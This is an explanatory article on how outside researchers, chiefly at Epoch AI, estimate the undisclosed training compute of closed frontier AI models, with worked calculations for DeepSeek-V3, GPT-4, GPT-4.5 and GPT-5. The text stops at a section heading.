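# Estimating the training compute and cost of closed frontier AI models from indirect evidence

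## What training compute is and why outsiders must estimate it

Training compute is the total amount of arithmetic that computers perform to train an artificial intelligence (AI) model. The most capable models, called frontier models, come from a handful of companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Most are closed, meaning that customers can use them through a website or an app but the developers keep their inner workings private. Since 2023, most of these companies have also not disclosed how much computation and money they used to train each model. Outside researchers therefore estimate both figures from indirect evidence such as chip sales, satellite images of data centers, financial reports and test scores. The most prominent of these researchers work at Epoch AI, an independent nonprofit institute founded in 2021.

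Laws in California and the European Union place extra duties on developers whose models are trained with more than a set amount of compute, and many forecasts of AI progress extrapolate from past growth in training compute.

### What happens in a training run

A language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots, is a very large mathematical function. Its behavior depends on its parameters, numbers that the training software adjusts. GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, has 175 billion of them. Before training, the parameters are random, so the model's output is random too.

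Developers start by collecting text and splitting it into tokens, which are words or fragments of words. In pretraining, the first stage, they run this text through the model, which calculates at each position a probability for every token that could come next. The software then computes the loss, which measures how far those probabilities were from the token that did come next. It works backward through the model to calculate how a small change to each parameter would lower the loss, and adjusts the parameters accordingly. This cycle repeats over hundreds of billions or trillions of tokens. In the simplest designs every token involves every parameter, so the amount of arithmetic grows with the number of parameters multiplied by the number of tokens. Many newer models use only some of their parameters for each token, which makes the total harder for outsiders to estimate.

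A freshly pretrained model can continue a passage of text but makes a poor assistant until it goes through post-training. Much of this stage consists of reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a task, such as a mathematics problem or a piece of code, a grader scores the attempts, and the software adjusts the parameters to make answers like the high-scoring ones more likely. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) reports that models learn skills such as solving science problems and writing code during post-training. Pretraining loss does not depend on post-training, so a developer can publish that loss, as OpenAI and Anthropic both did in late 2026, without revealing anything about post-training.

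A single chip would take far too long to train a frontier model, so developers split the work across thousands of AI chips. The chips exchange results over a fast network and run together for weeks or months.

### The units

A FLOP, or floating-point operation, is one addition or multiplication of two decimal numbers, such as 3.7 × 2.4. A person doing one every second without rest would need about 32 years to reach a billion. Totals for AI models are so large that researchers write them as powers of ten, which makes it easy to forget that 10^26 FLOP is ten times as much as 10^25.

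Counting FLOP requires conventions. In *Estimation*, Epoch AI's guide to filling in its database, a multiplication and addition that the chip fuses into one step counts as two FLOP, and an operation counts the same regardless of how many bits represent each number. The second rule matters because chips process shorter numbers faster. Vladimir Nesov, an independent analyst, notes in *Slowdown After 2028* that a cluster using 8-bit numbers performs about twice as many operations in the same time as it would using 16-bit numbers. Two estimates that assume the same chips and training time can therefore differ by a factor of two.

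FLOP/s measures the speed of a chip or a cluster of chips in operations per second. The Nvidia H100, an AI processor, has a peak speed of about 10^15 FLOP/s. A person doing one sum a second would need 32 million years to match one second of its work at that speed. Real training falls well short of the peak because chips spend time waiting for data from memory and from each other. The share of peak speed that chips achieve is called utilization, which Epoch AI puts at around 30% to 50% for large runs. At 40%, one H100 would need about 25 years to repeat the training of GPT-3 and nearly 8,000 years to perform 10^26 FLOP. Reaching 10^26 FLOP in 100 days would take about 29,000 H100s.

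Companies also use many kinds of chip, including older and newer Nvidia models and Google's TPUs. To add them up, analysts convert them to H100-equivalents, the number of H100s with the same computing speed. According to Nesov, an A100, the H100's predecessor, counts as 0.3, and a package from Nvidia's later Blackwell generation counts as 2.5. The world's AI chips came to around 20 million H100-equivalents in May 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). If all of them could work on one model at 40% utilization, they would perform 10^26 FLOP in about three and a half hours. That isn't possible in practice, but it shows how small a single training run is compared with the capacity of the world's chips.

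### Why compute became a yardstick

Compute would be a technical detail if it did not go along so regularly with results. In 2020 Jared Kaplan, Sam McCandlish and colleagues trained a large set of language models of different sizes and found that loss followed a power law in each of three quantities: the number of parameters, the number of tokens and the compute. For compute, the scaling law has the form

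L ≈ k × C^(−α)

where L is the loss, C is the training compute, and k and α are constants that researchers fit to the data. In words, every tenfold increase in compute lowers the loss by the same percentage. If α is 0.05, close to what the 2020 study measured, that percentage is 11. Goldstein, in *Scaling laws*, points out that it is no surprise for a larger model to do better. The surprise is that the improvement stays on a straight line, on a graph with logarithmic axes, over many orders of magnitude.

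This regularity let developers plan. *(Mis)Fitting* (Li, Kudugunta and Zettlemoyer, 2025) describes how researchers test settings in small training runs and extrapolate to the large one. The regularity also helped developers raise money, because a team could ask for many millions of dollars and be fairly confident of producing a valuable system, according to a passage that Willison (2023) reposted on a programming weblog. The scaling law is less useful to outsiders, who don't know which constants hold inside OpenAI or Google. Li and colleagues found that published studies disagree even on the best ratio of tokens to parameters, because researchers fit different equations to models that they trained in different ways.

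Outsiders also need compute figures to tell how much of AI progress comes from developers using more compute and how much comes from better methods. More compute requires chips from a very small number of factories, as well as data centers and electricity, all of which take years to build. Better methods require none of these. *AI leaders say they want transparency* (Bachler, 2026) compares this distinction to one from the Industrial Revolution, when it mattered a great deal whether output was rising because people worked longer hours or because machines let each of them produce more. If compute has driven most of the recent progress in AI, physical shortages could slow it down, but if better methods have, progress could continue or speed up with little warning.

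Estimating training compute has become more pressing in 2026. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra and Denain (2026) calculated for the evaluation organization METR that the loss of OpenAI's models has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than it did from 2022 through 2025. Under a fixed scaling law, even a steady decline in loss takes ever larger multiples of compute, so more chips alone are unlikely to explain the acceleration. Better methods probably account for a good part of it, which makes compute a poorer guide to a model's capabilities than it was a few years ago. The compute figure has also become more informative, because researchers would need it to measure how much the methods have improved.

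### How disclosure ended

Developers used to publish these numbers routinely. OpenAI's 2020 paper on GPT-3 reported 3.14 × 10^23 FLOP of training compute, along with the model's size and its 300 billion training tokens. Google's 2022 paper on PaLM stated that the model had 540 billion parameters and was trained on 780 billion tokens of text, from which readers could calculate a total of about 2.5 × 10^24 FLOP.

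That changed in March 2023, when OpenAI withheld GPT-4's size, hardware, training compute and training data makeup from its technical report, citing competition and safety. Google withheld the size of PaLM 2 two months later. Developers generally keep compute secret for competitive reasons. Anthropic's McCandlish acknowledged that even the company's partial disclosure in December 2026 had a competitive downside, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), a Chinese news report.

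Some companies kept publishing their training compute, mostly those that let anyone download their models. Meta, for instance, reported 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP for the largest version of Llama 3. Epoch AI uses Llama 3 and similar models as reference points when it infers the compute of closed models from their test scores. This method depends on reference models whose developers may use different data and techniques from the closed labs.

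Ritchie (2026), in *AI leaders say they want to be transparent*, observes that companies have to know their training compute for regulatory reporting and could publish it the same day. A few regulators can see some of these figures, but everyone else has to estimate them.

### Who makes the estimates, and for how many models

Epoch AI does most of the public work of estimating training compute. Its database covers more than 3,700 machine learning models from the 1950s to today, and Our World in Data's *Notable AI models* charts the notable ones. Epoch AI marks a model as notable if it meets any of five tests: it beat the best earlier results, researchers cited it heavily, more than a million people used it each month, it mattered historically, or its training cost more than a million dollars. Each entry also shows the source of its compute figure. Some figures come from the developer. For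 the rest, Epoch AI's staff may have counted operations from the model's size and data, worked from the chips and the time they ran, converted a known training cost into compute, or compared test scores. The estimates also draw on Epoch AI's separate public datasets on data centers, chip sales and the finances of AI companies.

SemiAnalysis, a research firm that covers the chip industry, sells much of its data to subscribers. In July 2023 it published a detailed account of GPT-4's design and training hardware, which OpenAI did not confirm. Individuals also publish their reasoning on forums, where readers can criticize it. One of the most persistent is Vladimir Nesov, who writes on the forum LessWrong. In *Model size scaling in 2023-2031*, he reasons from the cost of running models for customers. He argues that if current hardware can serve a model of a certain size cheaply, developers have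 little reason to keep their biggest models much smaller.

Estimates of GPT-4's training compute rest on secondhand reports. Nesov puts it at about 2 × 10^25 FLOP, based on roughly 24,000 A100 chips. That would be more than 60 times the compute of GPT-3. The reports Epoch AI used allowed only a rough guess at the hardware and the duration, so it gives its estimate its lowest confidence grade, "speculative", meaning that the true value could plausibly be 31 times higher or lower. Similar totals from several analysts add little confidence, since they may all have started from the same leak.

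The newest models often lack even a speculative compute figure. In December 2026, Our World in Data sorted a timeline of the leading models by whether each had a figure from its developer, an estimate from Epoch AI, or neither. Ritchie reports that none has a figure from its developer, and nearly all of those from the past year have no estimate either. Half of the wider group of notable models are missing from the compute chart because researchers could not estimate their compute, and most of the missing ones are frontier models.

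These gaps affect the available figures. Epoch AI calculates that the training compute of frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, and lists Grok 4, from Elon Musk's company xAI, as the largest known run, at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. A larger run that left too little evidence to estimate would not appear in the record, and the growth rate is based only on models whose compute someone could estimate.

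Outsiders have four kinds of evidence for estimating undisclosed training compute. Physical evidence includes the size of data centers, their cooling equipment and the electricity they use. Commercial evidence covers who buys and rents chips, and how many. Financial evidence comes from company accounts, funding rounds and reports of what a developer spends on computing. Performance evidence is mainly the finished model's scores on standard tests, which analysts compare with the scores of models whose compute they know.

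## Which computation counts as part of a training run

Researchers who agree on every fact about a model can still give different figures for its training compute because they count different things. People often confuse three quantities. The compute of the final training run is the FLOP used to produce the released model's parameters, from the start of pretraining to the end of post-training. Development compute also includes the work that led up to that run, such as small trial runs, large failed runs and generating data with other models. The developer's total compute covers all of its models and research, plus inference (running finished models for customers).

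Counting only the final training run gives a much smaller figure than counting all R&D compute. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) compares OpenAI with two Chinese AI companies, MiniMax and Z.ai, using the Chinese companies' stock-market filings. Final runs took 9.6% of OpenAI's R&D compute spending in 2024 and, in roughly the following year, 12.3% of Z.ai's and 22.6% of MiniMax's. By Epoch AI's figures, about a quarter of OpenAI's total compute spending in 2024 went to inference, so final runs were only about 7% of the total. The MiniMax share is uncertain because it depends on a guess of $5 million to $51 million for one video model, and leaving out that family of models lowers the share to about 12%. These percentages are shares of spending, and final runs probably account for a somewhat higher share of the FLOP because experiments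 leave chips idle more often.

### What Epoch AI records

The training compute figure in Epoch AI's database covers the final run, including pretraining and any pretrained base model that the developer built on, but not experiments. Epoch AI's documentation is inconsistent about fine-tuning, which is further training of an existing model on a narrower set of data. The guide to estimation puts it in a separate column, while the list of field definitions describes the main figure as pretraining plus fine-tuning. The difference is small for most models but could be large for a model with heavy post-training. A reader would have to check the notes on that model's entry to know which rule the staff followed, and the notes often don't show this, since 709 of the 3,731 models have a named base model but only 260 have a figure for fine-tuning compute.

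Including the base model makes sense when comparing two models, but it causes double counting in totals across models. Denain and Wu therefore count a base model once if its developer released both the base and a fine-tuned version. Epoch AI does much the same in its list of models above 10^25 FLOP, where the many variants of Meta's Llama 3.1 405B share a single entry.

### Hard cases

*Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), an outside study for the European Commission's research center, proposes a rule for doubtful cases. A computation counts if it directly updates the final model's parameters or produces training inputs that depend on that model's current state. No other computation counts. The rule gives clear answers for some techniques and strained ones for others.

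**Reinforcement learning** clearly counts, including the inference used to generate the model's attempts at a task. The model has to make many attempts before it can learn from them, and those attempts depend on its current abilities. An extreme example is AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's 2017 system that learned Go by playing against itself. According to Erben and colleagues, it spent about 5.4 × 10^13 FLOP choosing each move and about 10^11 FLOP learning from it. Counting only the learning step would miss more than 99% of the compute.

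Whether an estimate included post-training mattered little for language models while post-training was small. Erben and colleagues estimate that fine-tuning the largest Llama 3 model took about 1% as much compute as pretraining it. For DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese reasoning model from January 2025, they estimate that post-training accounted for about 20% of the total. If reinforcement learning uses as much compute as pretraining, leaving it out halves the estimate. Chip time is a poor guide to the relative compute of the two stages, because chips achieve lower utilization in reinforcement learning. Denain and Wu assume utilization of 15% to 35% for pretraining and no more than 20% for reinforcement learning. At 30% and 10%, pretraining would use three times as many FLOP as reinforcement learning on the same chips over the same number of weeks.

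**Synthetic data** is text that one model generates for training another. Erben and colleagues exclude both the compute used to train the generating model and the compute used to generate the text, because the text can be reused to train any model, just as human-written text can. They acknowledge that the EU's AI Act lists synthetic data generation among the activities that count. The effect on the total depends on which compute is included. Running a model takes about 2 FLOP per active parameter per token, so a large model with a trillion active parameters would use 10^25 FLOP to generate 5 trillion tokens. That would add 20% to the total for a smaller model whose own training took 5 × 10^25 FLOP. Including the large model's training as well would always put the smaller model's total above the large model's, and if the large model generated data for five others, its training compute would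 be counted in all five totals.

Outsiders usually can't tell how much synthetic data a closed model was trained on, though developers occasionally say. Microsoft AI (2026) reports that it used no text from language models to pretrain MAI-Thinking-1. Epoch AI's list notes that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said no larger or more expensive model was involved in training Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

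**Distillation** trains a small "student" model to imitate a larger "teacher". In the strict sense, the student learns from the probabilities that the teacher assigns to every possible next token. For this kind of distillation, Erben and colleagues count the teacher's inference but not its earlier training. Training takes about 6 FLOP per parameter per token, and inference takes about 2. If the teacher is ten times the student's size and runs on every token the student trains on, its inference takes about 20 FLOP per student parameter per token, and including this raises the total more than fourfold.

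Many people also use "distillation" to mean training on another model's written answers, which the same rule treats as synthetic data and leaves out. Denain and Wu cite Anthropic's disclosure that MiniMax had extracted over 13 million exchanges from Claude for this purpose. MiniMax's figures include none of Claude's compute. The two kinds of distillation can transfer similar skills, so it is hard to justify counting only one, and Erben and colleagues list the question as unresolved.

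When a developer continues pretraining an older model, Epoch AI counts the compute from both the original and the continued training. If the original model took 4 × 10^25 FLOP to train and the developer trains it for another 10^25, the new model's figure is 5 × 10^25. Counting only the new training would make the figure five times smaller, although the model's abilities also depend on the earlier training. Multiplying the number of chips by Epoch AI's listed training time can miss the earlier compute, because that time excludes the training of a previously published base model.

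Adding up compute is less convincing when a developer combines several finished models. Ten models of 10^25 FLOP each add up to 10^26, but the combined model would probably be less capable than a single model trained with that much. Erben and colleagues suggest counting only the largest component's compute, but admit that a developer could exploit this by combining one large model with many slightly smaller ones, whose compute would not be counted.

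**Abandoned runs** do not count under Epoch AI's rule or that of Erben and colleagues, who argue that failed experiments add more to general knowledge than to any one model. Based on the shares above, including all of a developer's experiments would multiply the typical figure by four to ten. It would also require assigning experiments to particular models, though many serve several. But excluding abandoned runs makes the record depend on what companies choose to release. Epoch AI thinks GPT-4.5 was probably an attempt at GPT-5. If OpenAI had shelved it, one of the largest runs of its time would have been counted as research instead of as a training run.

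### GPT-5

OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025. It said it had trained the model on Microsoft's Azure supercomputers, but did not say how many chips it had used or for how long. Each earlier generation of GPT had used around 100 times the compute of the one before. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) argues that GPT-5 very likely used less compute than GPT-4.5, which had come out six months earlier.

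The main unknown is how much compute reinforcement learning used. Epoch AI allowed for 10% to 200% of the pretraining compute, and its median estimate for the whole run was about 5 × 10^25 FLOP. OpenAI hasn't said which base model it used, but if pretraining took 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, Epoch AI's estimate for the earlier GPT-4o, the total would be 4.2 × 10^25 FLOP with reinforcement learning at 10% and 1.1 × 10^26 at 200%. The range's midpoint on a logarithmic scale, about 45%, gives 5.5 × 10^25, close to the median.

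Whether GPT-5 in this example took less training compute than GPT-4.5 depends on the estimate for GPT-4.5. Epoch AI's list of large models gives 6.4 × 10^25 FLOP, inferred from test scores. GPT-5 would exceed that if its reinforcement learning used more than about 70% as much compute as pretraining, which is well inside the range. But Epoch AI's study of OpenAI's spending used evidence about the data center, including satellite images, and assumed 40,000 to 100,000 H100s running for 90 to 165 days. At 40% utilization, that is 1.2 × 10^26 to 5.7 × 10^26 FLOP, and even the low end is above the top of GPT-5's range. The hardware evidence is more direct than the inference from test scores, so Epoch AI is probably right that GPT-5 took less compute, though the size of the gap is much less certain.

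Epoch AI's explanation for why OpenAI trained its new flagship with less compute starts from the low cost of post-training. Until late 2024, developers typically spent about 100 times as much compute on pretraining as on post-training. In Epoch AI's example, a model costs $200 million to pretrain and $2 million to post-train. Tripling the pretraining would cost another $400 million, while tripling the post-training would cost another $4 million. With the new reinforcement learning techniques behind reasoning models, the second option improved the model at least as much. Epoch AI roughly estimates that these techniques also let a developer reach the same performance with a tenth of the pretraining, or $20 million in the example. That estimate is based on limited data and varies with the test.

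OpenAI could have applied the same techniques to GPT-4.5, but Epoch AI argues that the company lacked the time. Reinforcement learning is slower and more expensive on a larger model because the model has to generate every attempt, and OpenAI would have needed more experiments and more high-quality training tasks. Meanwhile, Anthropic's models were beating OpenAI's at coding, and many people had expected a GPT-5 since November 2023. A smaller model is also cheaper to serve to customers, though Epoch AI is unsure how much this mattered, since OpenAI could have distilled a large model into a small one.

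OpenAI was short of chips as well. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* reports an estimate by Epoch AI's Josh You that OpenAI had around 500,000 GPUs at the start of 2025. A run of 10^27 FLOP, the size the old pattern implied for GPT-5, would have needed at least 200,000 of them. It would likely have occupied about half of the company's chips for three months, when OpenAI also needed them for customers and experiments.

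GPT-5's final training run was probably smaller than GPT-4.5's, but its development effort was probably larger. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI's R&D compute spending was on course to rise from about $5 billion in 2024 to about $9 billion in 2025. These figures cover the whole company and rest partly on press-reported projections, so they can't show what GPT-5 alone required. Still, GPT-5's development spending would have been lower than GPT-4.5's only if its share of the budget was at most a little more than half as large. The explanation for the small final run, new post-training methods, also suggests a larger development effort, because such methods take many experiments to get right. The GPT-5 estimate covers only the final run, so it doesn't show that OpenAI was cutting back on compute.

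Epoch AI expected the dip to be temporary. By one estimate, developers could scale up this kind of post-training tenfold every four months. At that rate, its compute would grow from 1% of pretraining compute to 100% in eight months, and after that, tripling it would cost about as much as tripling the pretraining.

### Number formats and multiply-adds

Two totals that cover the same stages of training may still not be comparable, because they may count operations in different number formats. Much recent training uses BF16, a 16-bit format, and some developers have moved to the 8-bit FP8. The shorter format does not always double a chip's speed. For the Nvidia H800, a version of the H100 for the Chinese market, Denain and Wu use peak speeds of 9.89 × 10^14 FLOP/s in BF16 and 1.513 × 10^15 in FP8, a ratio of only about 1.5.

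Erben and colleagues find that models trained with the same number of FLOP in different number formats perform nearly the same, which supports Epoch AI's practice of counting all operations equally. But an outsider who knows a run's chips and duration but not its format can misestimate its FLOP. A cluster of 100,000 H100s running for 100 days at 40% utilization performs about 3.5 × 10^26 FLOP in BF16 and could perform up to twice that in FP8. Estimates based on the model's size and number of training tokens don't depend on the format.

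Counting every operation the same becomes harder to defend for designs that use even fewer bits per number. Erben and colleagues make this their rule, but for BitNet, an experimental design that stores most parameters in a single bit, they suggest dividing the usual count by about 38 to reflect the energy it saves.

Some papers count a fused multiplication and addition (a multiply-add) as one operation, while Epoch AI counts it as two, so the resulting figures differ by exactly a factor of two. GPT-3's 3.14 × 10^23 FLOP would be 1.57 × 10^23 multiply-adds. A reader who compares a figure in multiply-adds with one in FLOP, and also assumes the wrong number format, could be off by a factor of four even if their assumptions about the model, chips and training time are correct.

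## Calculating compute from operations or from chips and time

There are two ways to calculate training compute. Operation counting uses the model's size and the amount of data it processed, while the hardware method uses the number of chips, their speed and how long they ran. The European Commission (2025) names both approaches in its guidelines for AI developers. The two totals should agree when the information is complete, since both are counts of the same arithmetic operations, but outsiders rarely have complete information for either.

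### Counting operations

Most of the arithmetic in a language model happens in layers where each output is a weighted sum of all the inputs. The weights are the model's parameters. For each parameter, a chip multiplies an input by it and adds the product to a running total, which takes two floating-point operations (FLOP). A layer with 1,024 inputs and 4,096 outputs has about 4.2 million parameters, so it takes about 8.4 million FLOP per token. A forward pass through the whole model takes about 2 FLOP per parameter for each token.

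The backward pass, in which the software works out how to adjust the parameters, takes about twice as much. Epoch AI's *Estimating training compute of deep learning models* gives the reason. At each layer the software calculates how the loss would change with every parameter. It also calculates how the loss would change with every input to the layer, because the layer before needs that result for its own calculation. Each of these takes about as many operations as the forward pass, so the backward pass adds 4 FLOP per parameter. The adjustment itself adds very little, since it happens only once for a large batch of tokens. That leaves 6 FLOP per parameter per token:

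C ≈ 6 × N × D

where C is the training compute, N is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens the model processes, counting a token again each time the model sees it. For GPT-3, 6 × 175 billion × 300 billion is 3.15 × 10^23 FLOP, almost exactly the 3.14 × 10^23 that OpenAI reported.

The formula is approximate because it counts one multiplication and one addition per parameter for every token. The embedding table, which converts each token into a list of numbers, needs only a lookup. It held about 62 million of the 213 million parameters in the original transformer, the 2017 design behind nearly all of today's language models. Epoch AI's layer-by-layer count for that model was 7.0 × 10^18 FLOP, while the formula gives 9.6 × 10^18. This error shrinks in large models, where embeddings are a much smaller share of the parameters. But the formula undercounts attention, in which the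 model compares each token with others in the same passage, because longer passages need more comparisons but no more parameters.

Mixture-of-experts models need a much bigger correction. Some of their layers contain many parallel blocks, called experts, and a small routing component picks a few of them for each token. The other experts do no arithmetic for that token, so N has to be the number of active parameters. DeepSeek-V3, which the Chinese company DeepSeek released in December 2024, has 671 billion parameters. In its expert layers, each token goes to 8 of 256 experts and to one more that all tokens share. Only 37 billion parameters are active for each token, so using all 671 billion in the formula would overstate the compute 18-fold.

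*Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (Zhao, Deng and colleagues, 2025), by DeepSeek's engineers, gives the FLOP per token for four models, assuming passages of 4,096 tokens. Comparing the formula with these figures shows how far off it is after this correction.

| Model | Active parameters | 6 FLOP × active parameters | FLOP per token according to Zhao and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V2 | 21 billion | 126 billion | 155 billion |
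| DeepSeek-V3 | 37 billion | 222 billion | 250 billion |
| Qwen 72B | 72 billion | 432 billion | 394 billion |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 405 billion | 2,430 billion | 2,448 billion |

The formula's estimate is within 25% of the published figure for all four models. It is too low for the two mixture-of-experts models and slightly too high for Qwen, so no single correction factor would fix it. These errors are small compared with the other uncertainties about closed models.

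The formula covers pretraining only. In reinforcement learning, the model first generates each attempt, which takes about 2 FLOP per active parameter per token. If it then trains once on every token it generated, the total is about 8 FLOP instead of 6. D is harder to estimate because it becomes the number of tokens generated during post-training, which developers disclose even less often than the size of the pretraining data.

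### Multiplying chips by time

The hardware method multiplies four numbers:

C = n × p × t × u

where n is the number of chips, p is the peak speed of one chip in FLOP/s, t is the duration in seconds and u is the utilization. Epoch AI demonstrates it on Image GPT, a 2020 OpenAI model that learned to complete pictures. OpenAI disclosed only that the largest version took roughly 2,500 V100-days, meaning the work of one Nvidia V100 chip over 2,500 days. Epoch AI assumed 16-bit numbers, for which a V100's peak is 1.25 × 10^14 FLOP/s, and a utilization of 30%. The result is 8.1 × 10^21 FLOP, and two of the inputs are guesses.

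A chip's peak speed depends on the number format, and an unreported format can add more error to a compute estimate than an unreported utilization rate. MedBERT, a medical language model, was trained on one V100 for a week, but its developers didn't report the format or whether they used the chip's specialized matrix units. According to Epoch AI, those two omissions could change the estimate by a factor of four.

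Utilization falls short of 100% mainly because chips wait for data, and this problem has grown as processor speed has outpaced memory speed. Splitting a model across chips adds network delays. Zhao and colleagues report that about 2 of the roughly 20 seconds in a DeepSeek-V3 training step were "bubble", time that chips spend idle waiting for work from other chips. DeepSeek also reserved up to 20 processing blocks on each chip for moving data, so those blocks could not do the model's arithmetic.

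Hardware failures further lower utilization over a long training run. One broken chip or cable can stop thousands of other chips, and the engineers then have to restart from the last saved copy of the model and repeat the work done since. Failures are more frequent in larger clusters because they have more parts that can break.

Published utilization rates vary widely. Epoch AI collected figures of about 25% for GPT-3, 39% for Google's GShard and 56.5% for Google's LaMDA. A team from Nvidia, Stanford and Microsoft reached 43% to 52% when trying to maximize utilization. Utilization may be rising slowly. In a sample of large models, Epoch AI found that it grew by a factor of about 1.1 a year, but only 22 of the models had a utilization figure, and the 90% interval runs from 1.0 (no growth) to 1.2.

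Utilization is typically measured over a short stretch of training. *EvoSkillRec* (2026), a paper on recommendation systems, times 150 training steps after 30 warm-up steps, then divides the chips' measured FLOP per second by the A800's peak of 3.12 × 10^14 FLOP/s. This measurement leaves out the hours lost to crashes, so applying it to all the days between the start and end of a run would overstate the compute. The paper's baseline model reached only 1.43% utilization, because models of its kind consist mostly of embeddings and do little arithmetic. The usual 30% to 50% applies to language models.

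### Calibrating the two methods on DeepSeek-V3

DeepSeek-V3 is a good test case because DeepSeek published the inputs for both methods. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) gives 37 billion active parameters and 14.8 trillion training tokens. The operation count is therefore 6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion, or about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP.

DeepSeek also reported 2.788 million chip-hours on H800s, the basis of a widely quoted dollar figure for the model's cost. In that time, about 10^10 chip-seconds, the chips could have performed 9.9 × 10^24 FLOP at the H800's BF16 peak of 9.89 × 10^14 FLOP/s. The operation count is 33% of that maximum, which is the implied utilization.

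The compute count covers only pretraining, which took 2.664 million of the 2.788 million hours. Using only those hours raises utilization to about 35%. Replacing the formula's 222 billion FLOP per token with the 250 billion that Zhao and colleagues give raises the compute to 3.7 × 10^24 FLOP and utilization to 39%. Zhao and colleagues report 38.94%, or 43.73% if the count includes attention comparisons with later tokens, which the model never uses. Even for this unusually well-documented run, utilization ranges from 33% to 44%, depending on which hours and operations are counted.

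The match between 39% and 38.94% is weaker evidence than it looks, because both figures probably come from the same measurement of training speed. Zhao and colleagues measured 272.8 billion tokens a day on 2,048 chips. At that speed, 14.8 trillion tokens take about 54 days and 2.67 million chip-hours, almost exactly the reported number. This leaves no time for crashes, so DeepSeek probably calculated its hours from the training speed instead of adding up the time the cluster was occupied. The match confirms that the published inputs are consistent with each other, but the run may have taken longer than 54 days, with a lower average utilization.

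A utilization figure is also only usable with the peak speed it refers to. DeepSeek did most of the model's matrix arithmetic in FP8, for which the peak of its H800s is about 1.98 × 10^15 FLOP/s, twice the BF16 peak. The lower FP8 figure that Denain and Wu use, 1.513 × 10^15, belongs to a slower version of the chip. The run reached about 39% of the BF16 peak but only about 20% of the FP8 peak. Applying 39% to the FP8 peak would give about 7.4 × 10^24 FLOP, twice the 3.7 × 10^24 obtained by counting operations.

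Llama 3.1 405B took 30.84 million chip-hours to train, according to figures cited by Willison. At the H100's peak of about 10^15 FLOP/s, that is at most 1.1 × 10^26 FLOP, and the 3.8 × 10^25 that Meta reported is 34% of it. This is nearly the same utilization as DeepSeek's, although Meta used 11 times as many chip-hours, on chips with faster connections. Two runs are a small sample, but they make 35% of BF16 peak a reasonable default for pretraining. In an older comparison of a few models for which both methods were possible, Epoch AI found that the results differed by a factor of 1.7 at most.

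### GPT-4

The public figures for GPT-4 trace back to *GPT-4 Architecture, Infrastructure, Training Dataset, Costs, Vision, MoE* (Patel and Wong, 2023), a paid SemiAnalysis article published in July and based on unnamed sources. The details soon leaked, and a repost of them, *GPT-4 Tokens*, gives about 25,000 A100s running for 90 to 100 days at 32% to 36% utilization, for a total of about 2.15 × 10^25 FLOP.

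An A100 has the same peak speed as an A800. At that speed, 25,000 A100s could perform 6.1 × 10^25 FLOP in 90 days or 6.7 × 10^25 in 100 days. At the leaked utilization, the total is between 1.9 × 10^25 and 2.4 × 10^25. Epoch AI estimates 2.1 × 10^25, also from hardware and duration. A later Epoch AI analysis, *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs* (Lee, 2025), also uses 90 to 100 days.

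These numbers are less precise than they look. Dividing the leaked total by the two maximums gives 35% and 32%, almost exactly the leaked range for utilization, so whoever compiled the figures probably calculated utilization from a total obtained another way, likely by counting operations. Other reposts of the leak give about 280 billion active parameters, out of 1.8 trillion, and about 13 trillion tokens, and 6 × 280 billion × 13 trillion is about 2.2 × 10^25. If so, the hardware estimate doesn't independently confirm the operation count. An analyst who used only the chips and the days, and assumed the usual 30% to 50% utilization, would get 1.8 × 10^25 to 3.4 × 10^25.

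Utilization is thus a minor source of error for GPT-4, changing the estimate by less than a factor of two. The main risk is that the leaked chip count or duration is wrong. OpenAI has confirmed neither, and an error in either changes the total proportionally. If only half of the 25,000 chips worked on the run, for example, the estimate is double the true figure. A utilization of 32% to 36% is not low compared with GPT-3 or Llama 3.1, although the leak describes it as low and attributes this partly to "an absurd number of failures" that forced restarts. It would be fairly good for an average that includes the time lost to failures.

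### GPT-4.5

No leak directly gives the number of chips or days used to train GPT-4.5. In its study of OpenAI's spending, Epoch AI assumed 40,000 to 100,000 H100s and 90 to 165 days. Each range runs from the 10th to the 90th percentile, so Epoch AI saw a one-in-five chance that the true value lay outside it. The chip count is based partly on satellite images of a Microsoft data center in Goodyear, Arizona, and the duration on Epoch AI's judgment that the run likely began in May 2024 and ended in September.

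Epoch AI estimated the cost of the run by multiplying chip-hours by a rental price, which doesn't require a FLOP total. The FLOP figures here are calculated from Epoch's inputs and are not a published estimate. At 10^15 FLOP/s per chip and 35% utilization, slightly less than the 40% in the earlier comparison with GPT-5, 40,000 H100s running for 90 days perform 1.1 × 10^26 FLOP, and 100,000 running for 165 days perform 5.0 × 10^26. The geometric midpoint is about 2.3 × 10^26. The true range is probably somewhat narrower, because the smallest cluster is unlikely to have had the shortest run, or the largest cluster the longest.

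The chip count contributes most of the error. Its high value is 2.5 times its low value, compared with 1.8 times for the duration and 1.7 times for utilization, which ranges from 30% to 50%. These ranges don't account for the effects of training across several clusters. Amin Tootoonchian, OpenAI's chief system architect, said that the compute for GPT-4.5 "was not available as part of one cluster", so the company had to train across several, according to *GPT 4.5*, a page of notes on the model. If some of those clusters were outside Goodyear, a count of the chips there is too low. If he meant separate groups of chips at the same site, the count may still be right. Training across clusters could also have lowered utilization, because connections between clusters are usually slower than connections within one.

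The choice of number format probably changes the estimate by much less than a factor of two. FP8 has twice the peak speed of BF16, so OpenAI could in principle have got well over 35% of the BF16 peak by using it. But DeepSeek used FP8 for most of its arithmetic and reached only 39%.

At 35% utilization, even the smallest cluster would have taken 53 days to reach the 6.4 × 10^25 FLOP inferred from GPT-4.5's test scores, much less time than the shortest duration in Epoch AI's range.

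### Why Epoch AI prefers counting, and when it can't

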